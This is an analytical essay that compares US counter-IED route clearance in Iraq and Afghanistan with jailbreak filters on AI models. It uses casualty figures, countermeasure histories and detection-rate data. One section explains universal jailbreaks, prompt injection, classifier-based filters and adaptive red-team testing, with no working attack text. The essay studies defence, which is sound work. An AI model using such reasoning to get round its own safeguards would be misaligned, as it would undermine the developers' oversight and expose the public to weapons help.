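# Counter-IED route clearance in Iraq and Afghanistan as a precedent for jailbreak filters

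## What are route clearance and jailbreak filters, and why compare them?

Route clearance is the military task of searching a road for bombs and removing or destroying them so that other people can use it. US combat engineers did this work in Iraq and Afghanistan for most of both wars. A jailbreak filter is a program that checks requests to an AI model and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. The two are worth comparing because both face opponents who adapt. Insurgents saw how the engineers found bombs and changed the next ones, and people who want forbidden help from an AI model reword their requests when a filter stops them. The US military also spent heavily on pursuing the people behind the bombs, which raises the question of whether AI companies should put more effort into pursuing the people behind misuse.

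### The bombs and their toll

An improvised explosive device, or IED, is a homemade bomb. *The Enduring IED Problem* (Tranchemontagne, 2016) gives the formal definition, which is broader and covers any explosive weapon "fabricated or emplaced in an unconventional manner" to kill, destroy, harass or hinder movement. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the term usually meant a bomb hidden in or beside a road. A vehicle or person set off some of these bombs, and someone watching set off others by wire or radio. The military calls planting an IED "emplacement" and the number planted in a given time the "emplacement rate".

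Tranchemontagne attributes the appeal of IEDs to their low cost, the small risk to the bomber compared with an ambush, and a variety of designs that made countermeasures hard to develop. He dislikes the phrase "weapon of choice", arguing that many groups would have preferred missiles or mortars and used IEDs because they had nothing better. If he is right, a lower success rate alone would not have persuaded insurgents to give up the bombs.

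IEDs killed more Americans in the two wars than any other weapon. Shell, a Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both countries, wrote in *How the IED Won* (2017) that they killed more than 3,500 Americans and wounded more than 30,000. He attributed 60% of all US deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to IEDs. Official figures are lower. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022), attributed 48% of 2,189 deaths in Iraq and 45% of 2,016 deaths in Afghanistan to IEDs.

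Part of the gap arises because the official totals include accidents, suicides and other deaths that the enemy did not cause. Without those deaths, the IED share in Iraq rises to about 59%, almost exactly Shell's figure. His total is harder to reproduce. ABC News, in *The Danger of Roadside Bombs*, reported at least 894 IED deaths in Iraq by early 2006. Adding those to the official count for later years gives roughly 2,850. That sum omits only the early years in Afghanistan, so Shell's total of 3,500 is probably somewhat high.

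The bombs also restricted where troops could go. Shell describes soldiers who were ordered to protect the population but instead sped past it in massive armoured vehicles, or left the roads and drove through farmers' fields. In Iraq, according to Tranchemontagne, coalition forces devoted considerable resources to keeping the main supply routes open, while lesser roads were often impassable. Route clearance was meant to restore freedom of movement. In Jackson's *Route clearance patrols, the men out front* (2012), a platoon leader in Kandahar province says his engineers cleared roads so that supplies could reach outlying bases and other units could get to their objectives.

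### An ordinary clearance patrol

Combat engineers, also called sappers, find the bombs, and separate explosive ordnance disposal teams disarm or destroy them. In Iraq in 2004, sappers searched mostly by eye. *Sappers Become Improvised Explosive Device Hunters in Iraq* (Kimmons, 2004) described a company whose soldiers went out three or four times a week, drove down the middle of the road at 10 to 15 miles an hour, and stopped whenever something looked suspicious. They had cleared more than 50 IEDs since February, including 13 in one week in July, though a squad leader admitted that they had found some "the hard way".

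Later patrols relied on two vehicles, the Husky and the Buffalo. The Husky has a single seat, drives at the front and uses ground-penetrating radar to detect buried objects. Its front and rear break away in an explosion so that the driver's compartment in the middle survives (Proseus, 2018, *Route clearance unit gets new components for life-saving mine detection vehicles*). The Buffalo is a far larger armoured truck with a long hydraulic arm for digging into suspicious spots to see what is there, which engineers call interrogation. In Edwards (2013), *Sappers lead the way! Dragoon RCP clears routes of IEDs*, a platoon leader calls the Husky "our main detection asset" and the Buffalo "our main interrogation asset". Other mine-protected vehicles follow with gunners, a medic, the patrol's commander and the disposal team, and sometimes a wrecker comes to haul away bomb-damaged vehicles.

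Clearance was slow. *The long, trying sweep for IEDs*, in the Phnom Penh Post, gave the usual pace in one part of Afghanistan as about 6 kilometres an hour, a brisk walk, on days that could last 12 to 16 hours. Drivers still relied on memory as well as radar. One of the Husky drivers Jackson interviewed said that when he reached a route he looked for what had changed since the last visit, and that he felt less pressure if nothing had.

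*Clearing the Way* (2010), a story by Sergeant Jon Dougherty carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a patrol by the Missouri National Guard battalion he served with. On 7 December 2009 a platoon set out to escort another unit to a base about nine miles away. Within an hour the soldier in the lead vehicle reported a signal from under the road, and the whole convoy stopped. The Buffalo moved up, dug, and uncovered an anti-tank mine with more explosives beside it. The disposal team spent another hour digging them out, moving them well away from the road and detonating them. Soon after the convoy set off again, an undetected bomb wrecked the Husky but left its driver unhurt. While the crew was loading the wreckage, insurgents in a nearby settlement fired mortars and rifles at them. The day before, an IED had destroyed another of the platoon's mine-hunting vehicles on the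 same route. Over three days two platoons ran into a dozen IEDs on one short stretch of road. Four of their vehicles were lost or damaged, but they had no casualties.

On other days the patrols dug and found nothing. A reporter for Stars and Stripes (2007) rode with engineers in Babil province, south of Baghdad, on a morning when the operator of the Buffalo's arm searched three suspicious spots and found no bomb at any of them. Each was a false positive, a harmless object that the searchers treated as dangerous, and each delayed the patrol.

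The company's commander told the same reporter that his soldiers had found three bombs for every one that exploded in his area. That is a found-and-cleared rate (the share of planted IEDs that someone finds and neutralises before they explode) of 75%. The figure comes from one captain, covers one area, and leaves out any bombs still in the ground. A month earlier, the company had lost three soldiers when their Buffalo rolled over an IED.

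Even a good count of finds and explosions doesn't show whether a patrol missed a bomb or an insurgent planted it after the patrol passed. Sergeant Major Todd Burnett, a combat engineer who spent about three years hunting IEDs in Iraq, told NPR, in *The IED*, that after passing along a road his unit asked itself, "are they putting it in, or did we miss it?" The remedy depends on the answer, because a better detector can catch a bomb that the patrol overlooked but could not have helped it find one planted an hour later.

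### JIEDDO and its three lines of effort

In October 2003, the Army set up a 12-member task force on IEDs. It grew into a joint task force of all the services, reporting to the deputy secretary of defense. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), Deputy Secretary Gordon England turned it into the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) on 18 January 2006, and a formal directive followed in February. In *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), the House Armed Services Committee reported a staff of 3,100, a budget of more than $4 billion a year, and total spending of nearly $14 billion on JIEDDO and its predecessors.

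The directive made JIEDDO responsible for coordinating everything the Defense Department did to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence". Shell quotes a former director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, who described the aim as making IEDs so costly and risky to use that the enemy "would move on to something else". Nobody expected to eliminate the bombs. Metz's standard is still demanding, because an armoured truck may save its crew, as it was designed to, without making IEDs any costlier or riskier for insurgents to use.

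JIEDDO divided its work into three lines, and the House committee calculated each line's share of the 2007 and 2008 appropriations.

"Defeat the device" accounted for 56%. It covers detecting, jamming, clearing and armouring against bombs that already exist. This includes route clearance, as well as jammers that block the radio signals used to trigger some IEDs. JIEDDO had fielded more than 37,000 jammers by the time of the committee's study.

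Attack the network, which took 30%, means action against the people who finance, supply, build and plant IEDs. An earlier Congressional Research Service paper described a typical cell in Iraq as six to eight people, including a financier, a bomb maker, an emplacer, a triggerman, a spotter and often a cameraman, whose videos helped win supporters. JIEDDO mostly supplied intelligence and forensic work, which combat units then acted on. It listed fingerprints, DNA and tool marks among the traces that could tie a device to a person.

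"Train the force" accounted for 12%, and staff and infrastructure for the remaining 2%. The training centre at Fort Irwin, California, prepared units before they deployed. At home bases, JIEDDO paid for practice lanes, which are stretches of road with mock bombs hidden along them. Because insurgents' methods kept changing, the trainers also questioned brigade staffs 90 days into a tour, halfway through it and after they returned, according to JIEDDO's *Train the Force*.

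In practice these lines overlapped, even though they competed for money, because clearing a road could yield evidence for the people attacking the network. In the House committee's invented but realistic example, a patrol lifts a bomb off a road, the bomb explodes without hurting anyone, and specialists recover a fingerprint from the fragments. The print matches a suspected bomb maker in a nearby village.

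The committee argued that the Pentagon began by rushing out jammers, armour and detectors from 2004. These were necessary to reduce casualties quickly, it said, but used alone they left the people planting the bombs "virtually untouched" and free to make and plant more.

### Language models, jailbreaks and filters

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. The same system that answers every other question also produces these refusals. It learned them through training and has no fixed list of banned sentences, so whether it refuses can depend on a request's wording and context.

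A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks work once, for one question. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because it works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a domain. A person trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions, and finding a new trick for each one would take far longer than reusing a single strategy. Universal jailbreaks are the focus of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filters at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

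In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider slips instructions to a model to turn it against its user. An instruction planted on a web page looks more like a roadside bomb than a jailbreak does, but the filters compared here with clearance patrols are meant to stop users who attempt jailbreaks.

A filter is separate from the model it protects. It is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort text, here into harmful and harmless. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer and can cut it off partway through. Cunningham and colleagues' newer design judges the answer together with the request. A classifier that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, much as the Husky marks a spot for the Buffalo.

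Filters have false positives too, for instance when a chemistry student asks an innocent question and gets no answer. A company could stop more jailbreaks by blocking anything faintly suspicious, but it would also refuse more harmless requests from ordinary customers. Cunningham and colleagues treat wrongful refusals and computing costs as limits on what a company can deploy. A filter also protects a model only where somebody runs the filter, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

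Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards on two of these, offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI reasoned that if safeguards are weak where developers have worked hardest, they are probably weak elsewhere.

Much of the public evidence about filters comes from red teams, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission and tell the owner what weaknesses they find. The military record comes from a war, in which the insurgents had every reason to keep the weaknesses they found secret.

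The value of a red team's result depends on how hard the team tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test defences against adaptive attackers who "explicitly modify their attack strategy to counter a defense's design" and spend considerable resources doing it. The usual alternative is to run a fixed list of old jailbreaks against the filter, which is like testing a mine detector only on last year's bombs. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how the filter will perform once attackers adapt to it.

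### The claim to be tested

An engineer in a Husky and a filter on a chatbot do similar jobs. Most of the road is safe and most requests are innocent, but attackers make the dangerous spots and requests look as much like the rest as they can. Attackers can also try again with little money or effort. NPR put the price of a bomb at about $30, in a year when JIEDDO's budget was $2.8 billion, and a new jailbreak attempt can take a few minutes of typing.

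People who compare route clearance with jailbreak filters tend to draw a three-part lesson from the wars, and some parts could be right even if others are wrong.

One part is that detection becomes less effective against an opponent who adapts. On the roads, this could mean that patrols found a shrinking share of the bombs over time, or that they found the same share or more, but at a rising cost and with no effect on how many bombs the insurgents planted. Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the other. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take it as typical that attackers develop new attacks against defences that used to work.

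Another part of the argument is that acting against the people behind the attacks works better. The House committee's complaint that the people planting bombs were left untouched suggests this, and Shell thought the military had more success raising the insurgents' risks than overcoming the cost advantage of their bombs. Counting arrests and raids can't settle the question. We would need to know whether insurgents planted fewer bombs afterwards and whether the raids were the reason, since much else was changing in both countries at the time.

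The last part is that both lessons carry over to AI. This would hold only if whatever made the roads hard to keep clear were also present when a company filters a model's traffic, and if the people behind jailbreaks were as easy to find and as hard to replace as a bomb maker in a cell of eight.

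## How did the bombs change as detection and protection improved?

Insurgents changed what set their bombs off, how powerful the bombs were and how much metal they contained. Most of these changes followed a particular American countermeasure, and where witnesses recorded the delay, it ran from a few months to about a year. The countermeasures generally worked against the bombs that existed when engineers designed them, and some remained partly effective after insurgents adapted.

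### Radio jammers and the return to wire

A bomber who uses a radio trigger can stay well away from the bomb, choose which vehicle to hit and leave unnoticed. Some jammers drown out the trigger signal by constantly transmitting noise on chosen frequencies, while others scan first and transmit only when they detect a signal they are programmed to block.

American troops entered Afghanistan in 2001 with only a few short-range jammers. By late 2002 the Navy had developed a better one, the Acorn, but bombers learned to switch frequencies. The Army then adapted a device that protected troops from artillery shells and called it Warlock Green. Militants found a way around that too "before long", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*.

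The dates are clearer for Iraq, thanks to a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007), the opening article, describes "a relentless cycle of measure, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure". In 2004 insurgents in some areas used radio triggers for 80% or more of their roadside bombs, and most of the transmitters were weak. The military began sending jammers specifically for weak signals that summer. A year later, low-power bombs had fallen from a large majority of radio-controlled devices to about 6% (Atkinson, 2007, *There was a two-year learning curve*). Insurgents then turned to high-power devices, which many of the jammers could not block, so the benefit lasted only about a year.

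Once jamming began to work, other insurgents quickly switched from radio back to wires, which jammers can't affect, according to briefing papers for American commanders obtained by The Washington Times (2005).

By early 2006, the jammers were hard to keep up to date because insurgents kept using new frequencies. An Army intelligence officer in Baghdad tracked the frequencies in a huge spreadsheet, which specialists in the United States used to work out new jammer settings. They then emailed the settings to units across Iraq. Atkinson (2007) reports in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* that this took weeks, and by then the spreadsheet had new frequencies in it. The jammers also interfered with friendly radios, so some patrols switched them off. A senior officer told Atkinson that investigators of some fatal attacks had found that proper jamming would have stopped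 the bomb. In April 2006, the Navy began sending electronic-warfare specialists to help units use the equipment, and results improved at once.

The jamming programme aimed to "put them back on the wire". A wire leads from the bomb to the person who sets it off, so a patrol has something to find, and the triggerman has to stay close enough for troops to catch him. By that measure the programme succeeded. In early 2006 radio-controlled bombs caused more than half of American combat deaths in Iraq. Eighteen months later they made up 10% of all IEDs there, while command-wire bombs had risen to 40% and victim-operated bombs, which the target sets off by driving or stepping on them, to more than a quarter. Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, writes that jammers "robbed the Iraq insurgency of its most potent weapon".

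The number of radio-controlled bombs probably fell along with their share of the total. Atkinson gives about 50 IEDs a day in January 2006 and about 100 a day in 2007, counting those that troops found before they exploded. If about half were radio-controlled at the start, as his account implies, their number dropped from roughly 25 a day to 10, while all other bombs rose from roughly 25 a day to 90. The jammers largely removed radio-controlled attacks, but insurgents more than replaced them with other kinds.

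By switching to victim-operated bombs, insurgents lost control over whom they killed, since farmers as well as soldiers could set them off. But they no longer had to wait nearby, which defeated the plan to bring triggermen within reach. Wires were also harder to find than planners had hoped. Airborne radar could not reliably detect a thin, lightly buried wire, and Iraq's roadsides were full of rubbish and stray wire that produced false positives. JIEDDO spent $67 million on a vehicle attachment for raking up wires.

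Another limit of jamming is that the bomb stays live, as the House Armed Services Committee pointed out. The patrol may drive past without knowing it was there, and the bomb can kill whoever comes next.

The committee put JIEDDO's spending on developing, buying, fielding and maintaining jamming equipment at more than $2.3 billion by late 2008. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) cites the same sum for the early Afghan war, but the committee gave it as JIEDDO's total to date, when JIEDDO was supplying both wars. The paper says insurgents responded to the jamming by simply switching to another trigger that cost about the same. Atkinson's total for 14 types of jammer was already above $3 billion in 2007, presumably because he counted money from outside JIEDDO.

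Shachtman's far higher figure, over $17 billion for more than 50,000 jammers, is probably wrong. That is about $340,000 each, whereas the Pentagon agreed in 2007 to pay about $72,000 each for a new generation. Shachtman may have mistaken the cost of the whole effort for the cost of the jammers, since a notice of a 2009 congressional hearing, KFFB's *Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Joint IED Defeat Organization*, gives almost $17 billion for the whole effort. The number of jammers is less doubtful, because JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) gives more than 47,000 purchased by that autumn.

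### Rollers, armour and larger charges

Victim-operated bombs required different defences. One was the mine roller, a set of heavy cylinders that a vehicle pushes along the road so that a bomb with a pressure trigger explodes under the roller rather than under the crew. The technology dates from the Second World War. JIEDDO's budget for fiscal 2007 included $113 million for rollers.

Insurgents responded by moving the charge away from the trigger, so that when the roller set the bomb off, it exploded under the vehicle behind. Trebbi and colleagues date the whole exchange to between 2006 and 2007, and they describe insurgents' adaptations in general as cheap or free. In *Defeating the IED*, Carr (2011), a Marine engineer who had worked on counter-IED operations in Iraq, still counted rollers among JIEDDO's most effective programmes. Both accounts could be right if many insurgents kept planting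 the older kind of bomb, which a roller could still defeat.

Armour had a similar history, with far higher stakes. In January 2005 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, agreed that no unarmoured vehicle should operate outside a secure base in Iraq. On 3 August that year a bomb buried in a road near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier and killed 14 Marines and their interpreter. It was now clear to both sides that a large enough charge under the road could destroy any American combat vehicle. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that such attacks in the Marines' part of western Iraq rose from a few a month to about four a day over the next year. By early summer 2007 buried bombs made up 15% of IEDs in Iraq but caused more than half of coalition deaths.

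The other threat to armour was the explosively formed penetrator, a bomb that fires a metal slug through a vehicle's side. It accounted for about 3% of roadside bombs in Iraq and 17% of American bomb deaths. Insurgents probably got penetrators because someone could provide them, rather than in response to American armour. The first confirmed one appeared in Basra in May 2004, eight months before Abizaid's decision. Hezbollah had used them against Israeli forces in Lebanon by 1997, and American officials suspected that Iran was supplying them to Iraqi groups. Heavier armour later gave insurgents more reason to keep using them.

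Jammers had no effect on penetrators, which usually had a trigger that sensed the heat of a passing vehicle. In May 2006, American troops in Iraq countered the trigger by carrying a heated decoy on a boom in front of the vehicle, which set the bomb off early. By autumn 2008, there were more than 16,000 decoys of a later model in Iraq.

The main protection against large charges was the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, whose V-shaped hull deflects blast from below. In 2007 the Pentagon agreed to buy at least 7,800 for about $1 million each. A Marine general called the MRAP "four to five times safer" than an armoured Humvee, the Army's standard light vehicle, though Pentagon officials conceded that penetrators and very large buried bombs could still defeat it. Smaller bombs, however, were no longer effective. A bomber who needs a larger charge has to find more explosive and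 move it unnoticed, so the armour probably made attacks harder even where it failed to save the vehicle.

The Taliban went through the same steps against Canadian troops in Afghanistan. The Canadians at first considered their Nyala armoured vehicles resistant to IEDs, and a single anti-tank mine was of little use against one. Trebbi and colleagues describe how the Taliban, after seeing their existing bombs fail, combined explosives into larger charges until they could destroy a Nyala and kill its crew.

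### Metal detectors and ground-penetrating radar

In Afghanistan the coalition also issued metal detectors in large numbers, and the Taliban turned to bombs with little or no metal in them. The coalition responded with ground-penetrating radar, which doesn't depend on metal.

Trebbi and colleagues date the radar's deployment to 2010, but that was probably when its use became widespread. JIEDDO began assessing a radar kit for the Husky in Afghanistan in the summer of 2008. The kit found victim-operated bombs before they exploded, and JIEDDO paid for more. The House committee recorded $33.1 million of spending on the system by that November. Radar-equipped Huskies were in use earlier, since Atkinson listed them among the successful technologies in 2007.

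Radar can detect bombs that contain little metal, but its operator has to tell a bomb from every other buried object, including the nonmetallic ones a metal detector ignores. An American aircraft that searched Iraqi roadsides with radar in 2004 kept reporting oil barrels and wrecked cars. A patrol that switches from metal detectors to radar may therefore find more low-metal bombs but also stop more often, and each stop exposes the crew to an ambush.

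### Iraq and southern Afghanistan

These exchanges differed between the two countries, partly because insurgents used whatever materials were available. Iraq was full of abandoned military munitions, and many of its early roadside bombs contained artillery shells. Radio transmitters were also common, because the invasion and later looting had wrecked much of the telephone network and left 27 million people relying on unregulated mobile phones, walkie-talkies and long-range cordless phones. These devices gave bombers a ready supply of triggers and made their signals hard to distinguish from ordinary radio traffic.

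According to JIEDDO, insurgents in Afghanistan had preferred victim-operated bombs since March 2007. *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan* (Pellerin, 2011) reports more detail from JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Michael Oates. Troops in the south faced almost nothing but fertiliser-based bombs with pressure-plate triggers, and bombs of those types made up 70% of attacks nationwide. In the east, where the main opponent was the Haqqani network, insurgents used more command wires and some military explosive. Remote-controlled bombs made up a very small share of the total.

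The most expensive equipment was therefore not always the most useful. Jammers had been the Pentagon's largest technical challenge in Iraq, but they did nothing against a typical bomb in southern Afghanistan, where rollers, metal detectors and radar mattered more. Carr argues that the heavy armoured vehicles from Iraq also could not be used effectively on Afghan terrain, and that casualties per attack rose as a result. Engineers had the same trouble with the 23-ton Buffalo, so JIEDDO fitted smaller digging arms to 20 lighter vehicles that could go where it couldn't.

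Jamming may have helped push Afghan insurgents towards pressure plates, as it had pushed Iraqi insurgents, since the coalition used jammers in Afghanistan too. But pressure plates are also cheap and simple, and Afghan insurgents might have preferred them anyway. The contrast between the countries also changed over time, as Iraqi bomb makers were themselves using more homemade explosive by 2007.

### How insurgents learned

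Insurgents could learn from each attack because they could see whether the bomb went off and whether the vehicle survived. Many Iraqi cells also filmed propaganda videos, which recorded which attacks had worked. Bomb makers could look at the vehicles already on the road, while American engineers had to guess what the next bomb would be like.

Insurgents also watched the searchers. In August 2004 the Pentagon began IED Blitz, an operation costing at least $3 million in which satellites, spy planes and drones monitored a 20-kilometre stretch of road near Balad, north of Baghdad. Insurgents apparently watched the drones take off from Balad airfield to work out when they could move safely. When bad weather grounded the aircraft for two days, six attacks followed. Analysts also concluded that local cells, which had spent hours or days preparing an ambush, now finished within two hours. Over ten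 weeks, 44 bombs exploded or were found by troops on the ground. An Air Force officer told Atkinson that he could not credit aerial surveillance with finding any of them.

Ground patrols were easier still to observe. Carr notes that an army fighting an insurgency stays in one area and depends on wheeled vehicles and a limited number of roads, so its opponents can predict where it will drive.

Insurgent cells could learn from one another, so one good idea could reach many of the 160 or more cells that a senior defence official counted in Iraq. The House committee noted that insurgents shared tactics over the internet. Intelligence reports described discs of instructions passing between cells, and freelance bomb makers advertised online with videos of their past attacks. Bomb-making knowledge also crossed borders. Trebbi and colleagues note that the Irish Republican Army gave technical help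 to armed groups in Colombia, Palestine and Spain, and that insurgents in southern Thailand based their bombs on Iraqi designs.

The military could not match this speed. A retired officer from the Pentagon's IED task force told Atkinson that "the enemy can change in hours, or days", and that his own side needed to change "at least in weeks". JIEDDO aimed to take 4 to 12 months to find and develop a countermeasure and 12 to 24 months to deploy and assess it. That was fast for the Pentagon, where buying equipment normally took years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), several defence officials said that protective equipment sometimes seemed less effective after only a few months in the field, but the paper gives no measurements of this.

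Both sides also had ideas that failed. Insurgents in Iraq began adding chlorine to bombs in October 2006 and tried it 16 more times, but the gas dispersed too quickly to have the effect they wanted. The Pentagon spent more than $2 million training honeybees to detect explosives before it withdrew support. It also sent 101 microwave emitters for use against penetrators, at $175,000 each, and then halted their deployment. Insurgents usually lost one bomb when an experiment failed, while the Pentagon often had to build and ship a new device before it learned the idea was bad.

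### What the Army had forgotten since Vietnam

Johnson (2017), a U.S. Army major, argues in *Getting it Right* that the IEDs of Iraq and Afghanistan resembled the booby traps of Vietnam in nature and effect. Army engineers in Vietnam swept roads every day and encountered improvised mines with so little metal that their detectors missed them, some forty years before the Taliban used the same approach.

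The Army wrote much of this down at the time. Its command in Vietnam issued a manual of lessons on improvised mines and booby traps in 1965 and revised it the next year, and a training circular followed in 1967. After the war, the Army turned to preparing for a conventional war against the Soviet Union. Its booby-trap manual fell out of use, and a shortened version ended up in the general manual on mine warfare. Johnson thinks the basic principles survived, but without the context that would have shown soldiers in 2003 how relevant those principles were.

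The Army had also upgraded its standard mine detector only once between Vietnam and the invasion of Afghanistan. Carr adds that in 2003 the American military had almost no mine-resistant vehicles, and that its attitude to minefields had been "we'll go where the mines ain't". Engineers received specialised route clearance equipment in 2005. The Army published an interim manual on defeating IEDs that year and a full one in 2007.

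The Army had let its electronic-warfare skills lapse when the Soviet threat disappeared, so in early 2005 many units received jammers that nobody knew how to use. It also discounted the warnings of an Israeli colonel, who repeatedly told the task force that penetrators would come next because Israel had already faced them in Lebanon. The insurgents' early lead therefore came partly from the Army's lack of preparation and partly from their own faster adaptation.

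## Did route clearance lose effectiveness?

Route clearance probably did not lose effectiveness overall. Troops found roughly half of the bombs that insurgents planted, and that share stayed about level or rose somewhat over most of both wars. Many individual countermeasures lost value as insurgents adapted to them, and the Pentagon had to keep buying new ones to maintain the overall rate.

All the published rates cover everyone who found bombs, including infantry on foot and local soldiers, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers in Huskies and Buffaloes.

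### The share of bombs found

*General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (Pellerin, 2010) quotes Oates, then JIEDDO's director, as saying that the detection rate had "hung at about 50 percent" in both wars since 2004. Shell, however, says the rate rose in both wars, from 40% in their earliest months to 60% by the end of 2011. For every 100 bombs planted, that would mean 40 explosions instead of 60, or a third fewer.

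Both accounts could be roughly right. Oates started his count in 2004, after the first months in Iraq, and he was speaking more than a year before Shell's period ended. The rate could have climbed to about 50% early on, stayed there for years and risen again in 2011. The two men may also have counted different things. Oates was talking about bombs "used against us". Shell does not say whether his rate includes caches, the bombs and bomb materials that troops seized before anyone planted them. In the Afghan records, adding caches raises the share found from 54% to 61%, which is about the size of the disagreement.

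The rate also depended on who was searching. Oates told reporters that troops on foot, with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog, sometimes found as many as 80% of the bombs, though they ran the greatest risk because they worked so close to the bombs. *As IEDs Multiplied In Afghanistan, Detection Rates Improved*, a news report carried by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, described Pentagon figures from the Afghan surge, when the United States sent large reinforcements. According to the report, foot patrols became "far better" at finding bombs even as the number of bombs soared. Some of Shell's improvement may therefore have come from more soldiers walking, or from soldiers getting better at searching on foot, neither of which would mean that vehicle patrols were finding more.

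### Attacks per casualty

Another measure is the number of IED attacks per coalition casualty (a soldier killed or wounded), which reflects the effects of armour and jammers as well as detection. In Iraq, according to Shell, the number rose from 5 to 20. In Afghanistan it fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, so each attack caused more casualties on average.

JIEDDO's own figures start from a higher casualty rate. Lieutenant General Metz testified in September 2008 that each IED had caused more than one coalition casualty in June 2003, and that insurgents now had to plant more than nine to cause one (House Armed Services Committee, *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats*, 2009). Metz called the success "dramatic", but June 2003 is a doubtful baseline because the bombs were still new and troops may not have recorded the ones that hurt nobody. Shell's figure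 of a fourfold improvement in Iraq is probably more reliable.

The ratio can also improve without troops becoming any more likely to survive an explosion. If the count of attacks includes bombs aimed at Iraqi police, every bomb that insurgents redirect from Americans to the police raises the number of attacks per coalition casualty.

Shell's Afghan figures are hard to reconcile with other counts. Defence IQ's *IED Hit Rate Demands More Action Against the Human Network* cites official figures of 14,661 IEDs planted in Afghanistan in 2010. At Shell's rate of 11 attacks per casualty, those bombs would have caused about 1,300 casualties. Yet Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012) attributes 8,680 American casualties to IEDs from 2009 to 2011, or nearly 2,900 a year. Shell may have counted attacks that caused casualties rather than the casualties themselves,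 but that would probably explain only part of the gap, so his figures are more useful for showing the trend than for estimating the number of attacks per casualty.

More powerful bombs or more exposed troops could explain the trend in Afghanistan. Shell writes that IED casualties spiked after 2010 because the surge put more soldiers on foot among the population. Soldiers on foot have no vehicle armour to protect them, so casualties per attack can rise even while patrols find a larger share of the bombs.

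### Nine years of Afghan records

The most detailed evidence comes from *Insurgent Learning*, by Trebbi and colleagues, which uses declassified US Central Command records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan from January 2006 to November 2014. Bombs exploded in 36,681 of these events, troops found and neutralised planted bombs in 43,420, and 14,578 were caches. Excluding caches, the records cover 80,101 planted bombs, of which troops found 54%. The data omit bombs that were never found and never exploded.

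Each record gives the location to within several metres and the time to within an hour. For explosions, it also gives who the target was and the worst result, which could be a death, a serious wound, a damaged vehicle or none of these.

Trebbi and colleagues first tested whether bombs became more likely to explode, rather than be found, as the war went on. They scored each explosion as 1 and each find as 0, and fitted a straight line to the scores over time. In some versions they adjusted for place and month of the year, so that a shift of the fighting into a more dangerous district would not look like a change in the bombs. The chance of an explosion rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from no change. A logit model, a standard alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, gave a small but statistically significant rise, equivalent to going from 37% in 2006 to 40%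 in 2014.

These estimates make a large, lasting improvement unlikely. In the most precise straight-line version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points in the explosion rate over the whole period to a rise of about 5. The interval in the least precise version includes a fall of nearly 9 points, which is still less than half of the 20-point gain that Shell reports, although his gain starts earlier.

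A straight-line trend can hide a rise followed by a fall. Muthukrishnan (2019), in *Insurgent_Learning_Capstone*, a student project at the University of Chicago, analysed weekly Afghan data for the same years. The share of bombs cleared started near 58% and fell by roughly 5 points, and he suggested that the decline in the last years might reflect the withdrawal of coalition troops. That would fit with Shell, whose study period ends just before Afghan forces took the lead. The records list the target only for bombs that exploded, so they don't show whether coalition and Afghan forces were equally good at finding bombs. American patrols could have kept improving while worse-equipped Afghan units lowered the combined rate.

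Trebbi and colleagues also found that the share of explosions that killed or wounded someone hardly changed for coalition forces. Their main model implies a rise from 30% to 32.5% over eight years, which was not statistically significant. A simpler model gave a rise of 0.6 percentage points a year, which was borderline significant. Explosions did not become less harmful to coalition troops in either model, despite billions of dollars' worth of new armour.

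Afghan forces did worse. In the simpler model, the casualty rate rose by about 2 points a year for the police and 1.3 points a year for army units without coalition support. For Afghan units with coalition advisers and equipment, one model showed a significant fall in the rate and the other no clear change.

The share of all explosions that caused casualties climbed to about 75% in the last years, mostly because of a change in who was being hit. From 2010, insurgents hit fewer coalition troops and more Afghans. About 30% of explosions against coalition forces caused casualties, compared with close to 50% for supported Afghan army units and about 75% for unsupported ones, which generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. The rate within each group changed much less than the overall rate, so the overall rise does not show that the bombs had become far deadlier.

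No region showed a steady decline in the bombs' effectiveness. They were less effective each winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues think the best bomb makers left with them. Muthukrishnan instead attributes the yearly cycle to learning, in which troops clear more bombs at the start of each season until insurgents adapt. The bomb makers' departure is a simpler explanation, and Muthukrishnan did not test his own against the dates when new equipment arrived.

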